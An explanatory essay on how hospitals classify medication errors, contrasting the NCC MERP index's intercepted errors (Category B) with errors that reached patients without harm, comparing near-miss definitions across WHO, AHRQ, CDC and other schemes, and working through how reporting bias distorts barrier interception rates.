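# Intercepted errors versus errors that reached the patient without harm

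## The medication error index and its test of whether an error reached the patient

A medication error is a preventable mistake in the handling or use of a drug, such as a wrong dose, a mix-up between two similar names, or a missed injection. Hospitals that record these errors divide the harmless ones into two groups. An intercepted error was stopped before the patient got the wrong treatment. In a harmless reached error, the patient received the wrong drug or dose, or went without a needed one, but came to no harm. The distinction matters to the hospital because an intercepted error may show that a safeguard works, while a harmless reached error got past every safeguard in its way, and the patient escaped harm through luck, tolerance of the drug, or later treatment. People who record failures in AI systems face the same choice about how to count those that hurt nobody.

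A widely used form of the distinction comes from the National Coordinating Council for Medication Error Reporting and Prevention (NCC MERP), a body of US health organisations and agencies. Its index sorts reported events into categories A to I, and the line between B and C separates errors that did not reach the patient from those that did.

### The path of a drug and the barriers along it

Mistakes can occur at any stage of a hospital patient's drug treatment. A prescriber, usually a doctor, chooses the drug and the dose. Someone then transcribes the order, copying or typing it into the record that everyone else will work from. The pharmacy dispenses the drug, a nurse administers it, and staff monitor the patient for its effects. *Medication Error Definitions* (2000) classes errors made between prescription and pharmacy as "processing" errors, including mistakes in writing down a spoken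 order. The Council's own definition of a medication error, reprinted in Gallagher and Melnyk's *25 Years of Building Medication Safety* (2020), is wider and includes the labelling, packaging and naming of drugs.

A barrier is a step or device meant to stop an error before it reaches the patient, such as a pharmacist's review of the order. Gallagher and Melnyk list others that the Council recommends, such as repeating a spoken order back to the prescriber and checking a label three times when giving a drug. A bar-code scan at the bedside automates the label check. Paul Seelinger of the equipment supplier Pyxis described it to the Council in February 2000 (NCC MERP, *Meeting Summary*, February 2000). The scanner confirms the identity of the staff member and the patient, checks that the drug, still in its packaging, is correct, and gives the reason if it is not. A year later, US veterans' hospitals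 had bedside bar coding on 92% of their wards, according to NCC MERP's *Meeting Summary* for February 2001.

To reach the patient, an error has to get past each of these barriers in turn. Suppose a pharmacist's review stops 80% of wrong orders, and two later checks each stop half of the wrong orders that reach them. Then 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.05, so 5% of wrong orders reach a patient. In general, if the barriers have interception rates r₁, r₂, … rₙ, the share of errors that gets through is (1 − r₁)(1 − r₂)…(1 − rₙ), where each rate is the share of errors arriving at that barrier that it stops.

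Measuring each barrier separately and multiplying the results works only if each barrier catches errors that slipped past the earlier ones as well as it catches errors in general, and often it does not. For example, a bar-code scan compares the product in the nurse's hand with the order on file, so if the order contains the wrong dose, the scan will find a match and raise no alarm. The number of checks left also depends on where the error starts. A wrong prescription must pass every check to reach the patient, whereas a nurse who picks up the wrong syringe at the bedside may have at most one check left.

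People also bypass barriers. In June 2001 David Horowitz of the US Food and Drug Administration told the Council about patients who were seriously injured or died after staff connected another gas to an oxygen line. According to NCC MERP's *Meeting Summary* (2001) for June, in almost all the cases someone without proper training had bypassed a safeguard on the connection, failed to read the labels carefully, or both.

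### From the 1996 draft to the present chart

The United States Pharmacopeia, which sets standards for drugs, brought fifteen organisations together as the Council in July 1995. A year later, the delegates began to consider how to grade errors. Hartwig, Denger and Schneider had already published a severity-based reporting programme in 1991, and the Council still cites it on the web page for its *Medication Error Index*.

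The minutes of that July 1996 meeting (NCC MERP, 1996) show that the first draft was more explicit about causes than the index is now. It had six classes. One held errors that did no harm "because they have been intercepted", and the next held errors that did no harm because they were "clinically insignificant". Delegates objected that clinical insignificance is hard to define (does an error that needed treatment qualify?), and several found the whole list too vague. They also disagreed about whether to grade the error or its outcome. LeRoy LeNarz, the delegate of the drug manufacturers' association, proposed scores from 0 for no error to 5 for death, with intercepted errors at 1 and insignificant ones at 2, but the group thought that this would not capture all the variables. On the second day the delegates returned to the index and approved it with "little discussion".

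In June 1999 the Council's secretary, Diane Cousins, gave delegates case studies as homework so that they could see "how confusing it actually gets" (NCC MERP, *Meeting Summary*, 1999). By October they had concluded that users needed a flow chart or decision tree and that the definition of "intervention" needed revision (NCC MERP, 1999). In February 2000 somebody suggested switching several of the categories, but the Council changed only the wording. In September it widened the definition of harm to include pain (NCC MERP, *Meeting Summary*, September 2000).

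The result, published in 2001, was an algorithm of yes-or-no questions and a circular chart with equal areas for the nine categories, which replaced the old list. The Council also loosened the causal requirement for the harmful categories, so an error qualifies if it "may have contributed to" the harm.

The latest revision, from 2022, changed the chart's colours. The 2001 chart had shown Category A, where no error has occurred, in red and death in green (NCC MERP, 2022). Category A is now yellow and death is red. Categories B, C and D shared a colour before the revision and still do, so the colours do not show where errors begin to reach patients.

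### The algorithm, question by question

In the NCC MERP (2001) algorithm, the user first determines whether an actual error occurred. If not, the event is Category A. If so, the user determines whether the error reached the patient. If it did not, the event is Category B, regardless of other details such as how dangerous the drug was or how close the error came to reaching the patient.

If an error reached the patient, the next question in the algorithm is whether it contributed to or caused the patient's death. If so, the error is in Category I. If not, the next question is whether the patient was harmed. An error that caused no harm is in Category D if the patient needed extra monitoring or an intervention to prevent harm, and in Category C otherwise. If there was harm, four remaining questions sort the error by whether the harm was temporary or permanent, whether it led to a hospital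 stay or lengthened one, and whether the patient needed life support.

The index itself, in the current text of NCC MERP (2022), groups the letters under four headings.

| Category | Heading | What places an event there |
|---|---|---|
| A | No Error | Circumstances could cause an error, but none has occurred |
| B | Error, No Harm | An error occurred and did not reach the patient |
| C | Error, No Harm | The error reached the patient and caused no harm |
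| D | Error, No Harm | The error reached the patient, who needed monitoring to confirm that there was no harm, an intervention to prevent it, or both |
| E | Error, Harm | The error may have led to temporary harm, and the patient needed an intervention |
| F | Error, Harm | The error may have led to temporary harm and to a new or longer hospital stay |
| G | Error, Harm | The error may have led to permanent harm |
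| H | Error, Harm | The patient needed an intervention to stay alive |
| I | Error, Death | The error may have led to the patient's death |

The index defines harm as impairment of physical, emotional or psychological function, or of the structure of the body, and any resulting pain. Monitoring means observing or recording relevant signs. A change in therapy counts as intervention, so a doctor who cancels the next dose has intervened.

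The scheme has no category that quite fits mild harm that resolves without treatment. Suppose a patient feels dizzy for half an hour after taking a wrong tablet, then recovers untreated. Category C does not fit because the patient was harmed, and Category E does not quite fit because its wording calls for an intervention. In February 2001 the delegates discussed whether harm presupposes an intervention. They reasoned that harm without one would be difficult or impossible to track, and accepted the algorithm on the assumption that it could not deal with such cases. Reporters therefore have to choose the closer category, and presumably record some mild harm as harmless errors.

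### One insulin order, five letters

A hypothetical case shows how a small change can alter the letter the index assigns to an error. A doctor wants a patient to have 10 units of insulin, a drug that lowers blood sugar and can kill in overdose. If the doctor writes "10U" by hand, it can look like "100".

Suppose first that nothing has gone wrong yet. A pharmacist notices that the ward's paper form invites doctors to write "U" after the number and reports the form as a hazard. This is Category A. (The risk was familiar to the Council, which at the same 1996 meeting told prescribers to spell out "units" and counted "U" among the especially dangerous abbreviations.)

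Suppose a doctor orders insulin as "10U" and a clerk enters 100 units. The pharmacist reviewing the order finds the dose implausible, calls the doctor and corrects it before anyone prepares the insulin. The error did not reach the patient, so it is Category B.

In the next version, the pharmacist is busy and approves the order. The bedside scan confirms the right drug and the right patient, and matches the dose on file. The nurse injects 100 units. The patient is severely resistant to insulin and has just eaten a large meal. Nobody notices anything wrong until the next morning, when someone reviewing the chart discovers the dose. The routine sugar readings have stayed in the safe range and the patient needs no further attention, so the error is Category C.

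The nurse might instead realise the mistake a few minutes after the injection. If staff start a glucose drip and measure the patient's blood sugar every 15 minutes through the night, and it never falls too low, the error is category D. If the blood sugar falls and the patient becomes shaky and confused before the glucose takes effect, but still goes home on the planned day, the error is category E. If the patient has to stay in hospital an extra night, it is category F.

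In categories C to E, the hospital's barriers failed in the same way. The pharmacist missed the order, the scan passed the dose and the nurse gave the injection. The cases differed only in how the patient's body responded and what staff did afterwards. Only the step from B to C depended on whether a barrier stopped the error before the injection. This is slightly odd in an index whose stated purpose is to rank errors by the severity of their outcome, since the patient is unharmed in both B and C.

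### Why an omitted dose counts as having reached the patient

Both the index and the algorithm include a note that an error of omission "does reach the patient". The Council does not explain the rule there, but it follows from testing whether the error, rather than the drug, reached the patient. When a nurse forgets an injection, the error is that the patient goes without it, and once the time for the dose has passed, no barrier can prevent that.

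Small changes of wording can undo this. Medical Algorithms' *The National Coordinating Council for Medication Error Reporting and Prevention (NCCMERP) Categories* paraphrases Category B as an error in which "the medication did not reach the patient". Read literally, that counts every forgotten dose as an intercepted error, although nobody intercepted anything. This could affect many reports, since PowerPak's training course *Module 15. Medication Safety and Error Prevention* cites a large voluntary database in which omissions were the most common type of error.

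The rule doesn't clearly settle how to classify an omission that staff catch before the patient misses a dose. For example, a doctor might forget to order a patient's epilepsy drug on admission, and a pharmacist might notice an hour before the evening dose is due. The note makes no exception for omissions caught in time, so read literally, it puts this error in category C or higher. But the pharmacist's check stopped the error before the patient missed anything, so B seems the better answer and fits the reason behind the rule.

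### What B, C and D leave out

Category B does not record what stopped the error. In the insulin case, it was a pharmacist whose task was to review orders. The event would also have been B if a visiting student had glanced at the screen and asked about the number, or if the patient had gone home before the dose was due. Only the pharmacist's call is evidence that a barrier works, and other schemes separate such planned recoveries from unplanned ones. A Pennsylvania press release, PR Newswire's *Near Miss Event Analysis Improves Barcode Medication Administration Process*, uses "near miss" for events that did not reach the patient because of "chance or active effort by caregivers". The Council's definition of B mentions neither, so a count of B reports is not by itself a count of successful checks, even though "intercepted" suggests that it is.

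Category C does not show why an error caused no harm. The wrong drug may have been harmless to anyone at that dose, as a second vitamin tablet would be, or it may have been dangerous to most people but given to one of the few who could tolerate it. A hospital would want to respond very differently to these two cases, but it cannot tell them apart from the category alone.

Category D combines two largely unrelated kinds of case. Some patients only needed monitoring, which showed that they were well. Others, like the patient on the glucose drip, needed treatment to keep them from harm. That treatment was a last defence, though it came after the error had reached the patient. Grouping the two kinds together hides the cases in which treatment prevented harm.

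The border between C and D also shifts with the setting, because the algorithm asks about *extra* monitoring. A patient in intensive care whose blood sugar is already measured every hour may need no extra monitoring after a wrong insulin dose, so the error would fall in C. The same error in the same patient on an ordinary ward would fall in D. Reporters have to judge what was "required", and they may judge differently. *Interrater agreement with a standard scheme for classifying medication errors* (2007) measured how far users of a US error database agreed on 27 scenarios.

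### How the letters shift in use

Some users change the scheme on purpose. In a manual for documenting drug therapy interventions, USC (2012) kept the letters but applied them to events instead of errors, and grouped A to D as potential adverse drug events. This group includes both events that never reached the patient and events that reached the patient without harm. The records still include the individual letters, but the group total can't be used to judge how well barriers kept events from reaching patients.

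Others get B wrong. Relias Media's *MedMARx report may aid in error prevention* describes a B error as one that "may or may not have reached the patient", yet it gives a separate figure of 31% for errors that did not reach the patient, which could not be derived from the letters if B covered both. Pharmacy Times' *Decoding Medication Errors* (October 2025) describes B to D as errors that reached the patient but did no harm. That leaves no letter for an intercepted error, since A is for cases without an error. The article's first paragraph mentions that many errors are intercepted, so this is probably a mistake in summarizing. Two of its examples are also doubtful. It suggests that a late delivery of a blood thinner that does not harm the patient could be a B, which is right only if the patient still got the dose on time. It also puts a mild allergic reaction that needs treatment in F without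 mentioning a hospital stay, although the official wording points to E.

The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) made a more consequential change in its *Categories of Medication Error Classification*, a table in its medication reconciliation toolkit. Reconciliation compares the drugs a patient was taking with those now on order, typically at admission or discharge. The table keeps the nine letters and the omission rule, but from D upwards it rates what an error *could have* done, and C is for errors unlikely to cause harm. Failing to order a multivitamin the patient takes is C. Ordering an anticoagulant daily for a patient who takes it every other day is F, because the error could have put the patient in hospital.

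This makes sense for the purpose, because staff who find a discrepancy want to know how urgently to fix it and can't wait for the outcome. But the letters no longer mean what they mean in the Council's index. AHRQ's example for Category I, the letter for death, is a beta-blocker, a heart drug, that nobody reordered after an operation. If the patient did without it for a day and felt nothing, the Council's index would make this a C, or a D if staff had to monitor the patient's heart. A hospital that pooled reports from its reconciliation team with its ordinary incident reports would find Category I errors among patients who had gone home well, and could not distinguish them from errors that contributed to a death by letter alone.

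## How other reporting schemes separate planned catches, chance catches and harmless errors

The Council's letters apply only to medication, but hospitals also have to record falls, infections, faulty equipment and transfusions of the wrong blood. For a long time they had no common vocabulary for doing so. Runciman, Hibbert and colleagues (2009), in *Towards an International Classification for Patient Safety*, cite a survey that found 17 definitions of "error" and a review that found 24. They were drafting standard terms for the World Health Organization (WHO) so that hospitals and countries could compare their reports.

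### WHO's terms

WHO makes the same distinction as Categories B and C. It defines a near miss as an incident that did not reach the patient, a no harm incident as one that reached the patient but caused no detectable harm, and a harmful incident as one that harmed the patient. It uses the term "reportable circumstance" for a serious hazard without an incident, such as an intensive care unit that stays grossly understaffed for a whole shift.

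Runciman and colleagues illustrate the terms with a unit of blood. If a nurse connects it to the wrong patient's intravenous line and someone notices before the infusion starts, the event is a near miss. If the blood runs in and happens to be compatible, it is a no harm incident. If the patient dies of a reaction to the blood, it is a harmful incident. In this example, the error reaches the patient only when the blood begins to flow, even though the bag is already attached.

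"Near miss" in this sense covers errors caught by a scheduled check and errors caught by chance. WHO records the difference under two separate headings, "detection" (how someone discovered the incident) and "mitigating factors" (what kept it from progressing towards harm). WHO notes that detection may come from official or informal barriers. Safety researchers call the combination of detection and mitigation "recovery". For example, a recovery occurs when an alarm sounds on a breathing machine and a nurse reconnects the tube. An analyst can therefore separate planned from unplanned recoveries in WHO's framework, but only if reporters fill in these headings as well as the "near miss" label.

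WHO's scale of harm has no equivalent to the Council's Category D. Its "no harm" grade is for patients who have no symptoms and need no treatment, and its "mild harm" grade is for patients who have symptoms. The insulin patient whose blood sugar never fell too low because staff started a glucose drip in time had no symptoms but did need treatment, so neither grade fits.

Even so, competing terms remained in use. *The Conceptual Framework for the International Classification for Patient Safety* (WHO, 2009) has a 49-page annex of patient-safety concepts and their sources.

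### AHRQ's Common Formats and the question of what stopped the error

AHRQ maintains the Common Formats, which are standard definitions and data fields for reports that US hospitals send voluntarily to patient safety organisations. These organisations collect and analyse the reports in confidence. AHRQ (2024) defines an incident as an event that reached the patient, "whether or not there was harm". A near miss, or close call, is an event that did not reach the patient, and an unsafe condition makes an event more likely.

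The reporter chooses one of these three under the question "What is being reported?" "Incident" therefore covers both a harmless extra vitamin tablet and a fatal overdose, and only a separate field for the level of harm tells them apart. In the *Health IT PSO Analysis Final Report* (2014), about 60% of the events that involved health IT were incidents, 14% were near misses and 26% were unsafe conditions. The 60% includes an unknown number of errors that reached the patient without harm. Pooled figures like these can also mix definitions. AHRQ warned in its *Network of Patient Safety Databases Chartbook, 2019* (2019) that some older local systems used the same labels with different definitions.

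Howard University (2022) hosts a hospital reporting form that includes a question about what prevented the near miss from reaching the patient, which Category B lacks. The first answer option is "Fail-safe". The form comes from UHC, a consortium of university hospitals whose database held data in the Common Formats, so the question probably derives from AHRQ's specifications.

Oregon has a similar question for pharmacies, in use since 2013. Oregon Patient Safety Commission's *What prevented the event from reaching the patient?* offers these answers:

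- a fail-safe or safeguard worked effectively
- the pharmacist or staff member who made the error stopped it
- another pharmacist or staff member stopped it
- unknown
- other, with a description

If the fail-safe answer and another both seem to apply, the reporter must choose the fail-safe. This rule matters because most hospital barriers are people. When a pharmacist finds a wrong dose during a scheduled review, both the fail-safe and staff action answers fit, and the reporter files the event under fail-safe. If a colleague finds the error after happening to glance at the screen, the event goes under staff action. The fail-safe answers therefore approximate the planned recoveries fairly well. No answer covers a patient who spots the wrong tablet, or one who goes home before the wrong dose is due, so both presumably go under "other".

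The Oregon Patient Safety Commission asks this question right after "Did the event reach the patient?" and before the questions about death and harm. The rest of the sequence resembles the Council's algorithm, so one extra question would add the missing information to a scheme of that type.

AHRQ (2022) draws a related distinction for diagnostic errors. When staff find overlooked clinical data, the reporter can record whether they found it by chance, after a clinician requested a search, or through intentional tracking or monitoring. This separates planned from unplanned discovery, though the discovery may come only after the patient has gone without the right treatment.

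### England's "impact prevented"

England's National Patient Safety Agency used to divide incidents without harm into "impact prevented" and "impact not prevented". These headings describe whether the impact was prevented, not whether the error reached the patient, so they don't fully separate intercepted errors from errors that reached the patient without harm. For example, an antidote given in time prevents the impact of an error that has already reached the patient, and a reporter could reasonably file that case under either heading.

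The National Health Service (NHS) has since replaced the agency's national reporting system with the Learning From Patient Safety Events service. Nicholas Woodier, a former doctor who became a safety investigator, studied near misses in the NHS for his doctoral thesis, *Improving Patient Safety by Learning from Near Misses* (2023). He describes the new service as a store of incident reports from only parts of the NHS. He found no consistent definition of a near miss across the NHS, despite the agency's efforts in 2004 and WHO's later ones.

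### Van der Schaaf's model and the transfusion scheme built on it

The Institute of Medicine, a US advisory body, defined near misses much more broadly in its 2004 report *Patient Safety*. Under its definition, a near miss is an act or omission that could have harmed the patient but did not, "as a result of chance, prevention, or mitigation". This includes both intercepted errors and errors that reached the patient without causing harm. Tjerk van der Schaaf, who studied near misses in industry, co-wrote the report's chapter on near misses and, five years later, the paper with WHO's narrower definition.

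The chapter relies on a model of incidents that van der Schaaf published in 1992, often called the Eindhoven model. It runs as follows:

1. Something fails. The cause may be a human error, a technical fault, an organisational failing or some mixture of these.
2. The failure creates a dangerous situation, in which the risk is higher but nothing has happened yet.
3. The official defences come into play, such as a double-check or standby equipment. If they deal with the problem, the system returns to normal.
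4. If the defences are inadequate, people may still notice the danger, understand it and correct it in time. This informal recovery turns the event into a near miss. Without it, the event can go on to cause harm.

In this model, a pharmacist who corrects a wrong order during a scheduled review has returned the system to normal. An event is a near miss only if the official defences failed and someone informally made up for the failure. Hospitals use the term in nearly the opposite way, with the pharmacist's catch as the standard example. The Institute of Medicine valued near misses partly because they reveal these informal recoveries, which hospitals depend on every day and seldom record. But its definition is wider than the model's, since it also includes errors stopped by working defences ("prevention") and errors that did no harm even though nobody intervened ("chance").

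Transfusion specialists turned the distinction between defences and recovery into reporting categories. Their scheme was the Medical Event Reporting System for Transfusion Medicine (MERS-TM), and the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) drew on it for the definitions in CDC's *NHSN Biovigilance Component Protocol v1.3.1* (2011). There are four possible results:

| Result | Did a product related to the incident go into a patient? | What else defines it |
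|---|---|---|
| Near miss, planned recovery | No | A standardised process or a barrier designed to prevent errors led to the discovery |
| Near miss, unplanned recovery | No | Someone discovered the incident ad hoc, by accident or by a "human lucky catch" |
| No recovery, no harm | Yes | The patient had no adverse reaction |
| No recovery, harm | Yes | The patient had an adverse reaction |

Unlike van der Schaaf's model, this scheme counts planned catches as near misses, so successful checks stay in the record and analysts can compare them with the errors that got through. Canada's transfusion register uses the same division but with the terms planned and unplanned "discovery".

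The definitions depend on whether a product went into a patient. Taken literally, they class a case as a near miss if a bleeding patient needed blood and never received it. Under the Council's rule on omissions, the same case would count as an error that reached the patient.

These schemes also classify a near miss by how someone discovered the error, which is not always what stopped it from reaching the patient. Suppose a laboratory mislabels a unit of blood, the patient turns out not to need it, and a routine stock check finds the mistake a week later. A reporter could well record this as a planned recovery because a standard process found the error and nobody received the blood, even though the blood went unused only because the patient did not need it.

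CDC's scheme puts all errors that reached the patient without causing harm in one category. It puts a patient whose blood group was compatible by luck in the same category as one whom staff treated before a reaction could develop. The Council's index divides these errors between categories C and D, but it is less detailed than CDC's scheme for intercepted errors.

### The terms side by side

The table below places each scheme's terms according to whether the error reached the patient and what prevented harm.

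| Scheme | Did not reach the patient: planned check | Did not reach the patient: unplanned catch | Reached the patient: treatment prevented harm | Reached the patient: luck or tolerance prevented harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NCC MERP | B | B | D | C, or D with extra monitoring |
| WHO | Near miss | Near miss | No harm incident | No harm incident |
| AHRQ Common Formats | Near miss | Near miss | Incident | Incident |
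| England, older terms | Impact prevented | Impact prevented | Unclear | Impact not prevented |
| Institute of Medicine | Near miss | Near miss | Near miss | Near miss |
| Van der Schaaf | Return to normal | Near miss | Near miss, if staff improvised the rescue | Incident |
| CDC, after MERS-TM | Near miss, planned recovery | Near miss, unplanned recovery | No recovery, no harm | No recovery, no harm |

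Only van der Schaaf's model and CDC's scheme use separate labels for planned and unplanned catches. Under the Institute of Medicine's definition, a hospital with fifty near misses may have stopped all fifty errors before they reached a patient, or none of them.

### Three cases

A nurse brings a patient's pills to his roommate, who sees that they are not his own, does not take them and tells the nurse. PSNet's *Adverse Events, Near Misses, and Errors* (2019), a primer on a website that AHRQ runs, gives this example and classes it as a near miss. The Institute for Healthcare Improvement (IHI), a US non-profit organisation, uses almost the same example in its *Patient Safety Definitions*, where a patient recognises a wrong drug and refuses it. IHI calls this an incident and has a separate entry for near misses. Judging by WHO's blood example, the pill error would be a near miss, because the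 pills reached the patient's hand but did not enter his body. It is also a near miss in van der Schaaf's model, because the patient made up for a check that the nurse should have done.

*Near Miss with Bedside Medications* (Wu, 2011) discusses a 77-year-old man who came to an emergency department with a slow heartbeat. A doctor had a syringe of atropine, which speeds up the heart, placed at his bedside in case he got worse. He improved, and a pharmacist gave him ten pre-filled syringes of a blood thinner to inject at home. He packed the atropine with them. The next day he tried to inject it, but the syringe had no needle and the liquid squirted over his stomach. He phoned the pharmacist, who asked him to spell the name on the box and then told him to throw it away.

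Wu calls this a near miss, but it is less clear whether the error reached the patient. The man took the wrong drug home and tried to use it, which suggests an incident in AHRQ's terms and a no harm incident in WHO's. But none of the drug entered his bloodstream, and if reaching the patient requires that, both would call it a near miss. He escaped by luck, because the atropine had no needle only because staff usually inject it straight into an intravenous line. He was also due a dose of the blood thinner. If he missed it, that omission reached him under the Council's rule, whatever happened to the atropine.

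A nurse gives a patient blood meant for another patient, and it happens to be compatible. WHO classifies this as a no harm incident, AHRQ as an incident, and CDC as "no recovery, no harm". The Institute of Medicine would call it a near miss, because chance prevented the harm. A manager who read only "near miss" might think someone had stopped the transfusion at the bedside, when every check had failed.

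### Should "near miss" include errors that reached the patient?

Some of this confusion is accidental, but some reflects a real dispute. PSNet's primer and AHRQ's Common Formats come from the same agency, but the primer defines near misses more broadly, to include any error without clinical harm, whether "through early detection or sheer luck". Wu, a professor of medicine at Johns Hopkins, defends a similarly broad definition. He counts a harmless error as a near miss even if it reached a patient who was robust enough to tolerate it or who got an antidote in time. He thinks "close call" is perhaps the better name for the whole group.

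Wu gives several reasons to study these events together. They are much more common than harmful events, and people report them more often. Staff discuss them more openly because nobody was hurt and nobody fears a lawsuit. They show how people recover from errors, including rescues after the patient has received the drug. Their causes also appear very similar to those of harmful events.

Most of these are good reasons to collect reports of errors that reached the patient without harm, but a hospital could do that under a separate name. The broad term also makes report counts less informative. Wu cites Pennsylvania's reporting system, which receives more than 200,000 reports a year, 97% of them close calls, but readers can't tell from that percentage how many of these errors reached the patient.

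The claim about causes is more important, because if caught and uncaught errors had similar causes, an investigator could learn about one group from the other. Safety experts have generally assumed something like this since the 1930s. The Institute of Medicine accepted that nobody had firmly established it in health care, although railway research had found similar patterns of causes in near misses and in accidents with injury or damage. It also described a hospital study by Bates and colleagues (1995) in which modest overdoses were more likely to cause harm than massive ones, because staff were more likely to give them. The underlying cause, poor knowledge of the drug, was similar in both. So the errors may have started in the same way, but a hospital that studied only the ones it caught would see too many massive overdoses and too few modest ones.

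Woodier reached a similar conclusion in 2023, noting that researchers had questioned the assumption of common causes and had not validated it for different kinds of near miss. *Moments that matter*, a magazine article from the transfusion society ISBT, cites him among others for the principle that near misses often share their causes with serious incidents, but leaves out his reservations.

Woodier prefers the narrow sense of "near miss". An error can physically harm a patient only if it reaches them, and he thinks hospitals learn different things from errors that do and errors that don't. A clear boundary would also let researchers compare the same kinds of event. Some of the people he interviewed saw no need for one, since staff "should be reporting everything". That is a reasonable rule for what to report, but someone still has to sort the reports afterwards. Ordinary usage gives the narrow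 sense some support. In a 2009 poll by the Institute for Safe Medication Practices, most respondents took a near miss to be an event that had not reached the patient. Wu cites the same poll when he recommends "close call" for the wider group, so he and Woodier agree more about what the words mean than their definitions suggest.

Woodier's thesis also shows a disagreement about catches that a system makes automatically. He put four scenarios about a medicine to 14 people in health care and 22 in aviation, shipping, rail and nuclear power. Everyone called the harmful one an incident. For the other three, the most common answers were:

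| Scenario | Health care (14 people) | Other industries (22 people) |
|---|---|---|
| The patient took the medicine and by luck did not react | Incident (9) | Incident (14) |
| A nurse stopped the medicine before the patient took it | Near miss (10) | Near miss (14) |
| The system prevented the prescription | Near miss (7) | Non-event (21) |

The groups are small, but they differ widely in the last row. The people from other industries saw nothing to report because the system had worked as its designers intended. They wanted to investigate cases where only a person or luck had stopped the error, because those cases show where a stronger barrier is needed. Woodier largely adopted their view. He proposed defining a patient safety near miss as a case in which luck, or someone involved in the patient's care, interrupted events that could otherwise have reached and harmed the patient.

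This definition is a sensible way to decide what to investigate, but a poor basis for measuring how well barriers work. If a hospital treats a wrong order blocked by its prescribing system as a non-event, and the software keeps no log, the hospital cannot count the errors the system stopped or work out what share of errors it stops. Van der Schaaf separated a pharmacist's scheduled review from a student's chance remark, but this definition groups them together because both depend on a person.

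Some US hospitals praise near misses as "good catches", and Woodier found evidence that this encourages reporting. But he also cites research in which people who saw near misses as a sign of resilience went on to make riskier decisions. Praise makes sense when someone caught the error. If "near miss" also covers the compatible blood case, a hospital could end up praising a transfusion that nobody checked properly.

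For *Updating Eindhoven*, Woodier, Burnett and Sampson (2024) consulted healthcare professionals, regulators and people from other high-reliability industries. The participants described various situations that count as near misses in their fields, but did not clearly agree on a definition or even on the main features of a near miss. Woodier had suggested in his thesis that frontline staff do not need to know the definition, as long as they are supported in reporting whatever "almost happened". That can work if the form has separate questions for whether the error reached the patient and what stopped it, as Oregon's does, because analysts can then apply whichever definition they need.

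## Calculating a barrier's reliability from caught and missed errors

A barrier's reliability can be measured by its interception rate, the share of arriving errors that it stops. Calculating this rate requires the number of missed errors as well as the number caught. A pharmacist who catches 50 wrong orders has an interception rate of about 91% if there were 55 to catch, but only 10% if there were 500.

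For barriers in series, the combined rate R is the share of errors that at least one barrier catches. With two barriers, R = r₁ + (1 − r₁)r₂, where r₁ is the share of all errors that the first barrier catches and r₂ is the share of the remaining errors that the second catches.

An error that reaches the patient causes harm with probability h, which is separate from the barrier's reliability, R. The value of h depends on the drug, the dose, the patient's health and how fast staff notice and respond, so it reflects skilful rescues as well as luck. Out of N errors, the expected number that cause harm is N × (1 − R) × h.

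Health economists use the same two steps. Jones, Franklin and colleagues (2021), in *Costs and Cost-Effectiveness of User-Testing of Health Professionals' Guidelines*, modelled nurses' mistakes with an intravenous drug. Their decision tree first branches on whether a second nurse detects the error before the patient gets the drug, then on whether an undetected error causes harm.

In the letters of the NCC MERP index, if hospitals recorded every error, the combined interception rate would be

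R = B ÷ (B + C + D + E + F + G + H + I).

The interception rate excludes Category A because no error has occurred. Categories C to I count only in the denominator because their errors all got past every barrier before the patient. A harmless extra tablet in Category C therefore lowers the rate as much as a fatal error in Category I.

B also includes errors caught by chance, so the formula gives the share of errors stopped by any means. To rate the pharmacist alone, an analyst has to exclude errors caught by chance before they reached the pharmacy and count those caught by chance afterwards as misses.

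### One thousand wrong orders

Suppose doctors in a hospital write 1,000 wrong orders in a year. The figures in this example and its variations are invented.

The pharmacist catches 500 of the 1,000 wrong orders (50%). The nurse catches 200 of the remaining 500 (40%), and the other 300 reach patients. Of these, 15 (5%) cause harm and 285 do not. Together, the two barriers stop 700 of the 1,000 errors, a true interception rate of 70%.

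The index groups categories B, C and D under "Error, No Harm", which covers 985 of the 1,000 errors. A manager who used that 98.5% to measure reliability would wrongly count the 285 errors that the safeguards missed as caught.

The nurse stopped 200 errors and the pharmacist stopped 500, but only 500 errors reached the nurse. If the pharmacist caught 80% of the original 1,000 errors instead of 50%, only 200 would reach the nurse, and she would catch 80 of them at the same 40% rate. Her count would fall by more than half even though she was checking just as well as before.

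### Unequal reporting

Hospitals don't record every error. Suppose the reporting probability, the chance that an error is recorded, is 60% for intercepted errors, 5% for harmless errors that reached the patient and 80% for harmful ones. This pattern is plausible where pharmacists routinely log their calls to doctors and a harmless wrong dose may go unnoticed.

| | Errors | Reporting probability | Reports (rounded) |
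|---|---|---|---|
| Intercepted (B) | 700 | 60% | 420 |
| Reached the patient, no harm (C and D) | 285 | 5% | 14 |
| Reached the patient, harm (E to I) | 15 | 80% | 12 |

The hospital has 446 reports, and 420 of them are intercepted errors. Its apparent interception rate is 94%, against a true rate of 70%.

The distortion is easier to see in odds, the number of intercepted errors for each one that reached a patient. The true odds are 700 to 300, or about 2.3. Errors that reached patients have an average reporting probability of 0.95 × 5% + 0.05 × 80% = 8.75%. Intercepted errors are 60 ÷ 8.75 ≈ 6.9 times as likely to be recorded, so the recorded odds are 6.9 times the true odds, or 16 to 1. The recorded rate is correct only if the two reporting probabilities are equal.

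Reporting bias can also make barriers look less reliable than they are. The Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP) observes in *Why "Benchmarking" Error Rates Is NEVER a Good Measure of Performance* (2023) that practitioners are more likely to report an event if it was severe, came close to the patient or reached them. As'ad (2026) assumes something similar in *Near Miss Reporting and Organizational Learning in Health Care*, using an invented example with 10 reported near misses and 50 reported harmful incidents. If staff in the 1,000-order hospital reported 5% of intercepted errors, 30% of harmless reached errors and 80% of harmful ones, the apparent interception rate would be 26%, even though the barriers would still be stopping 70% of errors.

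Definitions can have the same effect as reporting habits. NCC MERP's *Statement on Medication Error Rates* points out that some organisations count only errors that reach the patient. Their records contain no intercepted errors, so the formula would give them an interception rate of zero.

### When the nurse relies on the pharmacist

Now suppose the nurse comes to trust the pharmacist and hardly looks at orders that have been through the pharmacy. She catches 10% of the errors that come to her instead of 40%. The barriers now stop 500 + 50 = 550 errors, so true interception falls from 70% to 55%. The number of errors that reach patients rises by half, from 300 to 450.

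With the first set of reporting probabilities, the hospital would have about 330 reports of intercepted errors, 21 of harmless errors that reached the patient and 18 of harmful ones. The apparent interception rate would fall from 94% to 89%, a drop of 5 points when the true drop is 15. A manager might even welcome the fall in reports of intercepted errors from 420 to 330 as a sign that doctors were making fewer mistakes.

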